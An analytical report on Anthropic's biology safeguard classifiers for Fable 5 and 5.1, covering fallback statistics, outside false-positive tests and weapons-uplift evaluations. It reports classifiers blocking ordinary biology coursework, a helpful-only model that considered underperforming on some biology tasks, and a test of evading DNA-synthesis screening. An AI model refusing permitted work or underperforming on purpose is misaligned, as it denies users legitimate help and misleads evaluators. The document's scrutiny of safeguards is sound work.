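Anthropic's headline number for the August update is a fall of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic gave the falls it expected in fallbacks for all reasons, including cybersecurity. These are smaller and vary a lot by product: roughly 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (its app for delegating office work to Claude), 17% on Claude Code (its programming tool) and 7% on the Claude Platform, where developers use the API.

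These figures are probably estimates, not counts from everyday use. The new classifier went live on 6 August and the announcement is dated the next day, so Anthropic had about a day of live traffic at most. Anthropic says the 85% comes from "our testing" but doesn't describe the test. It may have run the new classifier on a sample of older requests.

### Biology's share of the fallbacks

If biology fallbacks fell by 85% and nothing else changed, dividing the fall in a product's total fallbacks by 0.85 gives biology's share of that product's fallbacks before the update. On Claude.ai, total fallbacks fell by 67%, which gives an earlier biology share of about 79%.

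The first column of numbers below is Anthropic's, and the other two follow from it.

| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Claude Platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the 85% holds on every product, which Anthropic hasn't said. This hardly matters for Claude.ai, where biology must have caused at least two thirds of the fallbacks. Otherwise, even removing every biology fallback could not have cut the total by 67%.

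The Claude Platform figure is much less certain. Businesses using the API may ask more about drug discovery, which still triggers fallbacks in Fable 5. If biology fallbacks on the platform fell by only 35%, biology's earlier share would have been 20% rather than 8%. The overall 85% drop could still be right if most biology fallbacks came from the chat app.

The calculation also assumes that other fallbacks stayed the same, which may be slightly wrong. Before the update, a biology question at the start of a chat often moved the whole conversation to Opus. Now the conversation may stay on Fable 5, where other classifiers check the later messages and may stop one.

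Once Fable 5 falls back, Opus writes that answer and all later ones in the conversation unless the user switches back. In a conversation with 20 user messages, a fallback on the first could lead to 20 answers from Opus, while a fallback on the last leads to one. Both count as one fallback, so the number of Opus answers may have fallen by more or less than the number of fallbacks.

### What the spread means for users

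The update removed most interruptions for people who use the chat app. The reduction should be larger than the 67% average for those who ask about symptoms and lab results, but people who have only triggered the cybersecurity classifier should see no change.

Programmers gained much less because only 20% of Claude Code fallbacks involved biology. Cybersecurity probably accounts for most of the rest, especially after Anthropic introduced its stricter cybersecurity classifier on 1 July.

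The bigger improvement for programmers came with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than on Fable 5. Of every 100 Claude Code fallbacks before the August update, the biology change removes 17. If the 80 non-biology fallbacks all came from cybersecurity, a 60% cut would remove another 48. Part of that improvement comes from a rule change that lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities.

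The 7% on the Claude Platform is an average across very different customers. For a company that runs a symptom checker, nearly all fallbacks may have been for biology, so its total could drop by close to 85%. A company that reviews code may not notice the update.

The 85% figure applies only to biology fallbacks. The Next Web's summary of the update as "cutting blocked questions by about 85%" is right for biology, but Anthropic didn't expect total fallbacks to fall that much on any of the four products.

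### How much biology Fable 5 still hands off

An 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't show how often they still happen. If Fable 5 used to hand off 60 of every 100 biology requests, it now hands off 9. If it used to hand off 95, it now hands off about 14.

In June, Anthropic said the launch block covered "most" biology and chemistry requests, and in August it said the block covered "almost all" biology queries. If those phrases mean 60% to 95%, Fable 5 still hands off between one in eleven and one in seven biology requests.

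This estimate is rough. It assumes that people ask the same mix of questions as before and that the fallbacks Anthropic counted came from real biology questions. Some came from requests that merely looked like biology, such as Osmani's code with a variable named DNA. If there were many of those, the current rate for real biology questions could be quite different.

On the September launch page, Anthropic says the biology safeguards fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". In August, however, the 85% referred to all biology-related fallbacks, including those for virology and drug design.

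Both statements can be true only if fallbacks on advanced and dual-use requests also fell by 85%, or if harmless elementary questions made up nearly all of the old fallbacks. The first would be alarming because Anthropic says Fable 5 still hands those requests off. If "about 85%" can mean anything from 82.5% to 87.5%, and fallbacks on other biology requests didn't fall at all, elementary questions must have caused at least 94% of the old biology fallbacks.

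Anthropic introduces the September figure with "As we recently shared", so it is almost certainly the August number stated less precisely. That counts against the second possibility, which is otherwise believable because far more people ask about their health than design proteins.

### What happened to the other 850 requests

An 85% fall means that of every 1,000 biology requests Fable 5 handed off before the update, 150 still go to Opus 5 and Fable 5 answers the other 850.

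If the new classifier lets through nothing that the new rules are meant to stop, then all 850 were false positives under those rules. Some of the remaining 150 are also false positives, since Anthropic says that a number of very low-risk requests will still trigger the classifier. So at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks would have been mistakes under today's rules, although in June Anthropic meant to block many of them.

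But the count can't show whether the supposition is true. If 100 of the 850 were virology questions that the rules still guard, fallbacks would still have fallen by 85%, but the new classifier would have fixed 750 mistakes and made 100 new ones. Even if all 150 remaining fallbacks were correct, it would be missing 100 of the 250 guarded requests that the old one caught, or 40%.

Real weapons requests are even harder to see in these numbers because they must be extremely rare. Suppose one of the 1,000 came from someone trying to build a weapon. Fallbacks would fall by 85.0% if the new classifier stopped that request and by 85.1% if it missed it. Both figures round to Anthropic's "about 85%", and even without rounding, the miss would look like a tiny improvement.

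The count leaves out requests that neither classifier caught. Anthropic could find those only by searching the requests that Fable 5 answered, or by writing its own dangerous requests and seeing how many get through. Anthropic did check the new classifier, but it hasn't published a false-negative rate from that check or said how many requests it used or where they came from.

The 85% figure is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 interrupts people less often, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the filter still stops the people it is meant to stop.

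### How fewer than 5% of sessions could include nearly all biology

At launch, Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions trigger any safeguard. That seems low at first for a model that wouldn't explain hay fever.

Both can be true if few sessions involve biology. For example, suppose 30 of every 1,000 sessions do, and the safeguards trigger in 29 of those and in 19 of the other 970. They would then trigger in 4.8% of all sessions (48 of 1,000) and 97% of biology sessions (29 of 30).

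Some users did have nearly every session blocked. Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of "essentially every session", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*. The testing company Vals AI also reported refusals on almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

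The 5% isn't a false-positive rate either. A false-positive rate for biology would be the share of harmless biology requests that the classifier blocks, so sessions unrelated to biology wouldn't count. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify refusals but got no immediate reply.

It is tempting to combine the launch figure with the August ones. If 5% of sessions had a fallback and fallbacks on Claude.ai fell by 67%, perhaps fewer than 2% of chats now have one. That doesn't work, for several reasons:

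- The 5% is an average across all sessions, and Claude.ai may have been well above or below it.
- Anthropic published it on launch day, so the "early data" behind it must come from before the general release, when the users may have been quite different.
- It predates the July cybersecurity classifier.
- It counts sessions, and one session can contain several fallbacks.

### Anthropic's ranking of its classifiers

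Anthropic justifies charging for some blocked requests by saying on its help page that biology, distillation and frontier-model development are the categories "where our false positive rates are lowest as of September 2026".

The only other category on the page is offensive cybersecurity, so Anthropic is saying only that these three classifiers make fewer mistakes of this kind than the cybersecurity classifier. That standard is easy to meet, given the extra-wide safety margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards.

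The rate also depends on which requests it is measured against. Suppose users send 10 million harmless requests, 100,000 of them about biology, and the biology classifier wrongly blocks 5,000. That is 5% of the harmless biology requests but only 0.05% of all harmless requests. When Anthropic's researchers reported refusal rates for their earlier classifiers, they mostly used the second kind of figure. If the help page does the same, biology could rank well mainly because few people ask about it.

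The ranking is still mildly encouraging, because Anthropic would have struggled to call the June classifier's false-positive rate low in any sense a biologist would accept.

### What Anthropic would have to publish

Anthropic has already published much of this kind of evidence for cybersecurity. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model's classifiers flagged all the harmful test examples. It also reports how often they block harmless work, which it measured by sampling cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5.

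The tests can also expose a weak classifier. In one test, the safeguards on another Claude model, Sonnet 5, did not catch all the requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers a technique used mostly by attackers. The results therefore show both kinds of error for several models side by side.

These tests are limited because a test set can't show where a classifier fails once the classifier flags everything in it, and a language model that sorts sessions will make some mistakes. But the system card has no comparable section on the biology classifier. It says only that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

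To settle what the August update did, Anthropic would need to publish:

1. **Misses.** The share of guarded biology requests that the June and August classifiers each catch, using the same test set, with separate results for weapons work and dual-use research. Anthropic should say how many requests the set contains and who wrote them.
2. **Disguised requests.** The same comparison for requests that someone has deliberately reworded to get past the classifier. A classifier can do well on plain questions and badly on these.
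3. **False positives.** The share of harmless biology requests that each classifier blocks, with separate results for health questions, teaching and clinical work.
4. **Live counts.** The number of requests and fallbacks on each product for a few weeks before and after 6 August, split by the classifier that fired.
5. **A check of the newly allowed requests.** Biologists' verdicts on a random sample of requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one allows.

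The last test would check the 850 directly. If biologists read 1,000 newly allowed requests and found none that the rules guard, Anthropic could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all such requests were mistakes. That would rule out the example above, in which 100 of the 850 were guarded virology questions. It wouldn't rule out a few weapons requests among a million harmless ones, so Anthropic would still need the first two tests.

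## What outside tests and users found

Outsiders can check one item on that list, the false positives, because this takes only an account and harmless questions. Several people did so in June, within days of the launch. Outsiders have done much less testing since the August update, and most of it covers the use of Fable 5.1 for professional research, which the update wasn't meant to unblock.

### Before the update: 120 exam questions

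The most systematic test of the launch classifier is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a pseudonymous author. The author took 120 questions, the first 15 in each of eight subjects, from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A script put each question to Fable 5 in a separate Claude Code session, asked for only the letter of the answer, and recorded whether an answer or an error came back. The author then ran the same questions on Opus 4.8 as a control.

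Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
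| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | **43 of 120** | **0 of 120** |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked how long muscles take to rebuild a fuel called phosphocreatine after hard exercise. A third asked how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components, which is physical chemistry rather than biology.

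The 36% figure isn't very informative because it depends on which subjects the author picked. The rate would have been 0% for a test of only mathematics and philosophy, and 100% for one of only high-school biology. The author also counted virology questions as harmless, although Anthropic names virology as a dual-use field. Without the virology questions, 32 of the remaining 105 were false positives, or 30%. Counting virology as harmless is defensible, though, since these are exam questions with published answers.

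The results for individual subjects are more useful. Fable 5 blocked 32 of 45 questions (71%) in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, which the author chose as ordinary coursework close to the guarded topics. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so the true rate for similar questions is very likely above 80%. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, so the true rate there is very likely below 7%.

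The author emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, the difference could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the classifier treated both subjects alike.

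But the author's broader point, that the classifier didn't seem to distinguish biology coursework from research, doesn't depend on the gap being real. A classifier that could tell them apart should have blocked far fewer of the high-school questions, and this one clearly didn't.

In this test, blocked requests also didn't get an answer from Opus 4.8. When asked about giraffes, Claude Code returned an error message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". The author warned that when several agents work together, one such error can stop the whole session.

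### Before the update: scores that mix two models

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran into the same blocks when it evaluated Fable 5 before launch in cooperation with Anthropic. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. The rate was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and the company's own test of factual knowledge. Most of these fallbacks came on science questions. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is consistent with these rates, because benchmarks contain more science than most people's chats.

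When a fallback model answers some of the questions, the published score belongs to two models:

*Score = (share Fable 5 answered × Fable 5's accuracy) + (share Opus answered × Opus's accuracy)*

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had a combined score of 53%, with Opus 4.8 taking over 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the whole exam by itself. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 got about 54% of its own questions right. Mixing the two models' answers would then have hardly changed the score.

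It mattered a great deal on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI found so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity that it used Opus 4.8 as a fallback, as it explains in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). It also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* compares with the first:

| Test | Opus 4.8's answers included | Refusals counted as failures |
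| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

The gap of nearly 38 points on GPQA Diamond comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least that share of the questions, and probably slightly more, since Opus 4.8 will have got some of those wrong.

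Biology can't account for that many refusals, because only 19 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are biology, while 93 are chemistry and 86 are physics. Most of the launch filter's refusals were therefore on other subjects, almost certainly chemistry. The MMLU results support this. Fable 5 refused all the biology questions and three fifths of the chemistry questions in that test, and at the same rates it would have refused about 38% of GPQA Diamond.

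The higher GPQA score counts Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong, so neither measures what Fable 5 knows. In June, customers who had set up a fallback saw roughly the performance reflected in the higher score, while developers without a fallback saw that of the lower score.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often partway through, and Opus 4.8 took over. On the tasks that Fable 5 finished itself, it passed 22.8%, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. If the flagged tasks were otherwise similar to the rest, a hand-off to Opus 4.8 may have lowered the chance of success on a long task by about seven percentage points.

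Claude Code recorded these switches in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could unknowingly publish a score that mixed both models' answers. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), David Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, worried that the public and policymakers may underestimate what the best models can do if Anthropic's best model keeps reverting to a weaker one.

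### Before the update: journalists and scientists

Journalists got similar results with small, informal tests. In The Verge's test, Fable 5 declined questions about hay fever and mitochondria that were about as hard as the high-school questions from MMLU.

Business Insider asked Fable 5 to explain how cancer misinformation spreads online and break down some of the types. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8, although the question was more about the internet than cancer. Anthropic didn't dispute the result and said, much as it had told The Verge, that the safeguards had to be conservative.

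The filter may have started to loosen well before August. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on 10 June, the day after launch, but that Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article came out. One question asked twice can't show whether Anthropic had adjusted the filter or the filter was just inconsistent. Still, the blocks people saw in launch week may no longer have been in place on 5 August.

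Several scientists complained by name:

- **Derya Unutmaz**, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote on X that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.
- **Mike Famulare**, the disease modeler whose Claude Code sessions nearly all switched to Opus 4.8, reported that this happened even when the only thing he had typed was "hello!"
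- **Behnam Neyshabur**, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the model for turning away people who work on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported.

Neyshabur's complaint is weaker evidence about the biology filter because it was at least partly about the separate safeguard on AI development. He joked about the model becoming "a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part".

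Famulare's case is harder to explain. He reported that Claude had read no files and used no tools when the filter fired, and the word "hello" can't have been the cause. Claude Code doesn't trigger the filter for every user, since the MMLU tester also used it and got 45 answers outside science without setting off the filter. The cause is more likely something about Famulare's account or setup. Claude's memory of his earlier chats could have triggered the filter, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it did.

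An expert's complaint is good evidence that Fable 5 blocked a harmless request. It can't show how often blocks happen, because people rarely post about the questions a model answered. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal the opposite mistake, since an immunologist notices when Fable 5 won't discuss cancer, but honest users probably won't notice when it helps someone it should have refused. If complaints mostly stopped after August, the filter might have become more precise or just looser, or people might have lost interest in the subject.

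### After the update: research tasks on Fable 5.1

No outside group appears to have published a retest of Fable 5 since 6 August, but there are results for Fable 5.1, which has the same biology safeguards.

The largest set of outside tests comes from LatchBio, a company that builds benchmarks for AI agents in biology. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, the company reported on 10,552 runs of the model across its full set of tests. Fable 5.1 refused all the long tasks and nearly all the therapeutics and biosecurity tasks. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered 7 of 100.

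This is mostly what Anthropic said would happen, since drug development and virology were to stay blocked. The results are more interesting for where the line fell within research:

| Usually or always refused | Seldom or never refused |
| :--- | :--- |
| How viruses escape immunity or adapt to new hosts | Tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice |
| Resistance to antimicrobial drugs | Choosing statistical tests and writing data-cleaning scripts |
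| Interpreting disease-related copy numbers in the human genome | Counting genetic differences from a reference genome |
| Assessing how genetic variants affect a person's response to drugs | |

Almost anyone would call the first two rows on the left dual-use, but that label is harder to defend for the last two. A copy number is how many copies of a stretch of DNA a person carries, and interpreting it is close to interpreting a lab result, which Anthropic said Fable 5 should now do. LatchBio itself says the risk in these areas is less clear.

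Fable 5.1 wrote working analysis code and answered questions about mice, but refused to interpret human genomes. The organism therefore seems to matter a good deal, which complicates the idea that the filter judges mainly by activity, blocking help with making things and allowing help with understanding them. The results also suggest that the filter is narrower than Anthropic's September wording, which says that queries related to life-science research go to Opus, so a researcher who studies zebrafish may hardly notice it.

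In the biosecurity tests, Fable 5.1's refusals mostly came at once, which suggests that the filter reacted to the question. In the other tests, they usually came after it had begun the analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these later refusals, it had opened a type of file commonly used for single-cell gene-activity data. LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the filter, much like the spreadsheet of toxicity measurements in the first section.

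Fable 5.1's refusal rate varied with the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, it refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% of the time in another harness, Pi. A single refusal rate for Fable 5.1 in biology would therefore be misleading, even for one fixed set of tasks.

LatchBio found that when Fable 5.1 did answer, it avoided some mistakes that Opus 5 made. In one task, several tools had each listed deletions in a genome. Opus 5 combined all the lists and greatly overcounted, while Fable 5.1 kept only the deletions that at least two tools had found. In another task, Opus 5 treated repeated samples from the same people as independent. Mistakes like these are easy to miss, so a hand-off can make results less accurate without the researcher noticing. But LatchBio chose these examples, and it says that Fable 5.1 answered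 too few questions for a fair overall comparison.

### After the update: the benchmark firms again

Vals AI reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that refusals "remain frequent" on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity. It again counted fallbacks as failures on several benchmarks but doesn't list a second score for GPQA Diamond, which would have been the natural comparison with June.

Vals AI's report offers an indirect hint that the new filter lets through much more ordinary science. The company writes that the effect is largest on SRE Bench, where the score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%, or about 12 points. If it made the same comparison on GPQA Diamond, and if "largest" refers to the drop in points, then the drop on GPQA Diamond is now at most about 12 points, down from nearly 38 in June. But this inference relies heavily on one sentence, and "largest" could equally refer to the share of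 tasks that needed a fallback, which was 74% on SRE Bench.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index. This isn't directly comparable with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. A short science question uses far fewer tokens than a long programming job, so the share of tasks using fallbacks could have stayed at 8% or risen. Both figures also include cybersecurity fallbacks.

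The firm's September report gives Fable 5 a score of 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 53% in June, and does not explain the increase. Anthropic changed both the filter and the fallback model between those dates, and the firm may have changed how it runs the exam, so any score for Fable 5 should be reported with its date.

Results for Fable 5.2 are even more limited. LatchBio included it in a November benchmark of 64 tasks on vaccines and treatments for respiratory viruses, summarized in *Researching and Improving AI Agents for Biology*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a pass rate of 30.2%, and Fable 5.2 placed behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet line, at 18.8%. Nearly every task touches on virology, so refusals could explain Fable 5.2's position, but the summary doesn't include a refusal rate that would confirm this.

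### How to repeat the June test

The MMLU tester published the questions, the result for each one, and the scripts, so a retest would take an afternoon. It would also be cheap, because each question is a few lines long and each answer is a single letter.

A good retest would start with the same 120 questions in Claude Code, since LatchBio's results show how much the harness can affect the outcome. The tester should turn off automatic switching, or check the logs, so that an answer from Opus doesn't count as one from Fable 5. Claude's memory should also be off. Ideally, the test would run on Anthropic's own apps or platform, which got the new filter first. Opus 5 would replace Opus 4.8 as the control.

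The tester could then rerun the questions through the API, where the category label on each block would show whether the biology filter or another one was responsible. The June script couldn't identify which filter had caused a block.

If the 85% reduction applied evenly, the 43 blocks would fall to six or seven. Anthropic's announcement implies that high-school biology blocks should drop from 15 to nearly zero, because the company now wants Fable 5 to help people learn biology. Virology is harder to predict, and retesting it would help show whether the filter gives more weight to a question's educational purpose or its subject. Using all of the hundreds of MMLU questions in these subjects would also settle whether the filter treats the subjects differently.

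Anthropic may have trained the new filter on public exam questions, including these. Testing the filter on a few dozen newly written questions at the same level would guard against that.

None of this would show whether the filter still catches dangerous requests, but a test described in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* could. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine research tasks, based on published studies, and 46 fictional tasks that look like normal research but conceal a hazard. LatchBio ran them on 16 combinations of model and harness, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91.

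That is roughly what one would expect if the systems differed mainly in how readily they refuse and hardly at all in how well they tell routine tasks from hazardous ones. LatchBio blames the wording. The routine tasks were full of terms like "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs.

LatchBio gives no result for Fable 5 on this benchmark. Running the benchmark now would show how well the current filter separates hidden hazards from routine work, but not whether the August update made it better or worse at this. That comparison would require running the same tasks through the June filter, which only Anthropic can do.

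## Evaluations of what Fable 5 and Opus 5 could add to a weapons effort

Sending biology questions to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 makes a weapon less likely only if Fable 5 can give dangerous help and Opus 5 would give noticeably less. There is fairly good evidence that Fable 5 can give such help, although it comes mostly from small exercises that produced only written plans. The evidence that Opus 5 is weaker is limited, and Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on most of the tests given to both.

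The results for Fable 5, the stronger model, come from Mythos 5, which has the same abilities but no biology filter. For most exercises with people, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions much. Any effect probably made the model look weaker than it is.

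### The two thresholds

The current definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks.

CB-1 is the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons.

CB-2 covers only new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. The model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one.

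According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top programs, and "a small number" of specialists might mean hundreds. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the new model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising as AI improves, so Anthropic can't clear a new model just because last year's models offered the same help.

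CB-2 used to be broader, covering models that could "significantly help" with a novel weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The June system card already used the narrower wording that appears in the Risk Report Anthropic published on 14 August, so Anthropic judged Fable 5 by the narrower threshold from the start.

The difference in wording could change the verdict. Suppose a team that includes a leading specialist has a 5% chance of developing a new weapon without the model and a 15% chance with it, but would have almost no chance without the specialist, even with the model. Tripling the team's chance would seem to meet the old wording but not the new one, because the team still needs the specialist.

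Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable scenario to put first, but worries about considering only that one. He also expects that a leading AI company will treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the model narrowly misses it but obviously poses the risk the threshold was meant to measure. Anthropic did roughly that with Fable 5.

### What people could do with the model

Anthropic's June tests included four kinds of exercise with human experts.

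| Exercise | Who took part | Comparison | Main result |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Chemical uplift trial | 10 chemists with PhDs, working alone | 7 had the model, 3 only the internet | Moderate help, and more than the internet gave |
| Biological uplift trial | 5 teams of three | None described | Moderate to high help on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Crop-defense exercise | 6 teams of two | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | 2 of the 3 generalist teams beat every specialist team |
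| Expert red teaming | Specialists inside and outside Anthropic | Their experience of earlier models | The strongest model they had evaluated |

Of the two uplift trials, only the chemical one had a comparison group without the model. Outside experts graded the chemists' work, and Anthropic reports that the model gave significantly more help than the internet alone. But the comparison group had only three people, so one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result, and Anthropic doesn't publish individual scores.

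The trial also leaves out the most important comparison group for the hand-off, chemists using Opus 5. Anthropic would need this third group to measure what the hand-off achieves, because when the classifier blocks an attacker's question, the attacker gets Opus 5, not just a search engine.

According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the research institute RAND reported in 2024 that there was no statistically significant difference between planning an attack with AI and planning one with only the internet. That result is now mostly of historical interest because the models of the time were far weaker.

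In the biological trial, each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams said the model helped them with most steps of a catastrophic scenario, but stress-testing revealed critical gaps in every plan.

The crop-defense exercise gave the strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be close to CB-2. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered version of the fungus that causes rice blast, a crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on rice blast or its fungus, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

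Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. That may be right, but with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by pure luck. All six teams also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

The graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the teams worked about 36 times as fast, or 18 times if the estimate counts the days of one person rather than a pair. The speed-up is only an estimate, because the graders had to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. The exercise also didn't test the plans on real rice.

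Expert red teamers tried to get dangerous help from the model. Two biologists rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. Chemists rated its help at or near specialist level, and several experts said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte found it more capable overall than Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model before Mythos 5.

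The same experts found serious faults. Mythos 5 made arithmetic mistakes, invented citations and data, and gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions. It preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work. It often noticed a flaw in a plan and carried the plan out anyway.

These faults should hamper a novice much more than an expert, because an expert can spot a wrong number and correct it. Anthropic found that the model was more useful the more its users knew. The faults are therefore less reassuring about the well-funded expert teams that CB-2 is concerned with. Anthropic also expects better software and prompting to fix some of the faults, including the invented citations.

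### How Mythos 5 scored on automated tests

Automated tests are easier to repeat and compare, but they cover only small parts of a weapons effort. For known weapons, Anthropic reused three kinds of test from earlier models:

- Two long virology tasks test whether a model can plan a complex process from start to finish. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one and 0.91 on the other. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable.
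- A set of multiple-choice virology questions includes images. Mythos 5 scored 0.56, far above the experts' average of 0.221.
- A DNA design test measures whether a model can get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5 succeeded for 2 of 10 pathogens on at least one check. Even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all 10.

Earlier models had done about as well on some of these. On the virology questions, Mythos Preview scored 0.57. Opus 4.8, the fallback model when Fable 5 launched, scored 0.47, more than twice the experts' average. On the first long task, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 writing shorter answers and skipping small steps that earn points, not to a real loss of ability.

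These tests support keeping the older, narrow weapons filter, but they give little reason to add a much wider one for Fable 5. The case for the wider filter depends on evidence about new weapons.

One of the automated tests for CB-2 involves RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but didn't say what the scores meant. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people it describes as from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

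Mythos 5 made eight attempts. On average, it beat the 75th percentile of human participants on both design and prediction, and the 90th on prediction. One attempt produced a better design than any participant's. But the average attempt did not meet Anthropic's higher benchmark, which was to beat the best participant.

Anthropic then gave Mythos 5 more time, twice as many tokens, and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. It improved on most measures, particularly in predicting which sequences would score highest. Such improvement matters in a long research project, where scientists repeatedly learn from failed designs. But the RNA task tests a general skill, and Anthropic calls it an early indicator that is necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences.

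### The virus-shell test

The other automated CB-2 test is about adeno-associated virus (AAV), which doesn't cause disease. Gene therapies often use its outer shell to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Developers alter the shell to improve it, but some changes stop it from forming properly. A model that can predict which changes will do this could save them from making and testing many defective shells.

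Dyno provided 1,000 altered shell sequences that nobody had published, so no model could have memorized the answers. For each sequence, the model estimated the probability that a working shell would form. It could submit its answers only once and got no feedback.

The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen working sequence a higher probability than a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Anthropic compared the models with a basic use of ESM-2, an AI system trained on protein sequences. Anthropic considered a model's ability notable if it could beat ESM-2 by reasoning alone.

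Anthropic ran the test under five conditions, with eight attempts in each:

1. The model had only its own knowledge and reasoning.
2. It could also use ESM-2.
3. It could train its own system on public data about AAV shells.
4. It could train one on a large general collection of proteins.
5. It could train one on both collections.

Mythos 5 had the highest median score in all five. But passing the benchmark can't explain the new block, because every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beat ESM-2, and Anthropic hadn't put a filter as broad as Fable 5's on those earlier models.

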